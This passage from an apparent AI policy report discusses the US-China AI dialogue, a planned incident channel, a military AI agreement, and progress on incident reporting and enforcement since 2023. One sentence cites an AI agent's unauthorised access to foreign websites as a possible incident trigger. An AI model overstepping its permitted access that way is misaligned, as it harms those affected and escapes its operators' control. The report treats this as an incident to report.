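Scholefield and colleagues wanted incident reporting to begin before any treaty because they expected that governments might act only after concrete harm. Australia's government, for example, decided to require reports only after the Medicare breach.

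### The American and Chinese dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026) before their governments announced a regular dialogue in September 2026. Both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and expected the next exchange "by November", while China called it the AI Dialogue and expected the exchange in November.

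US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Research on cooperation between rivals would support a similar approach, since sharing testing protocols reveals less than jointly testing models for dangerous abilities.

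When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent reported an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). However, news coverage up to about 22 November mentions no separate session of the dialogue and no rules for the incident channel.

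The military agreement is important, but it places no duty on developers. Bessent's wording covers "major" military operations, and neither country can easily check how the other's armed forces make decisions. The talks took place three days after Washington tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

The planned US-China incident channel could affect developers sooner. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, or it would have little to pass on. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents count.

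Experts already differ on which incidents would trigger an alert through the channel. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. The lower threshold seems better to start with because officials could practise on minor cases before a crisis. But it would also produce more alerts, each of which might embarrass a company or reveal a weakness in a government's systems. Triolo warns that the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

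### What the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted in 2023

Before the Bletchley summit, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience hoped governments would move from broad promises to enforcement. It wanted companies to make detailed commitments that outsiders could easily verify, and governments to introduce reporting requirements. It also wanted both to discuss how enforcement would work. It suggested that governments might promise to establish regulation by a set date, such as the end of 2024.

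Companies have made some of their commitments verifiable. An outsider can now check whether a developer has published a framework, and will soon be able to ask six companies for the names of their auditors. But outsiders can still rarely verify that a filter works or that a test environment is sealed.

Enforcement began later than the Centre had hoped, and in few places. The European Commission has been able to act only since August 2026 and had fined nobody by early December. California's fines are too small to matter in the calculation above.

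Incident reporting has advanced further. Europe and California have deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and New York's take effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report. The Centre considered reporting requirements achievable and thought governments could begin at once, but Australia's reporting duty will come four years after that advice if parliament passes the promised bill in 2027.
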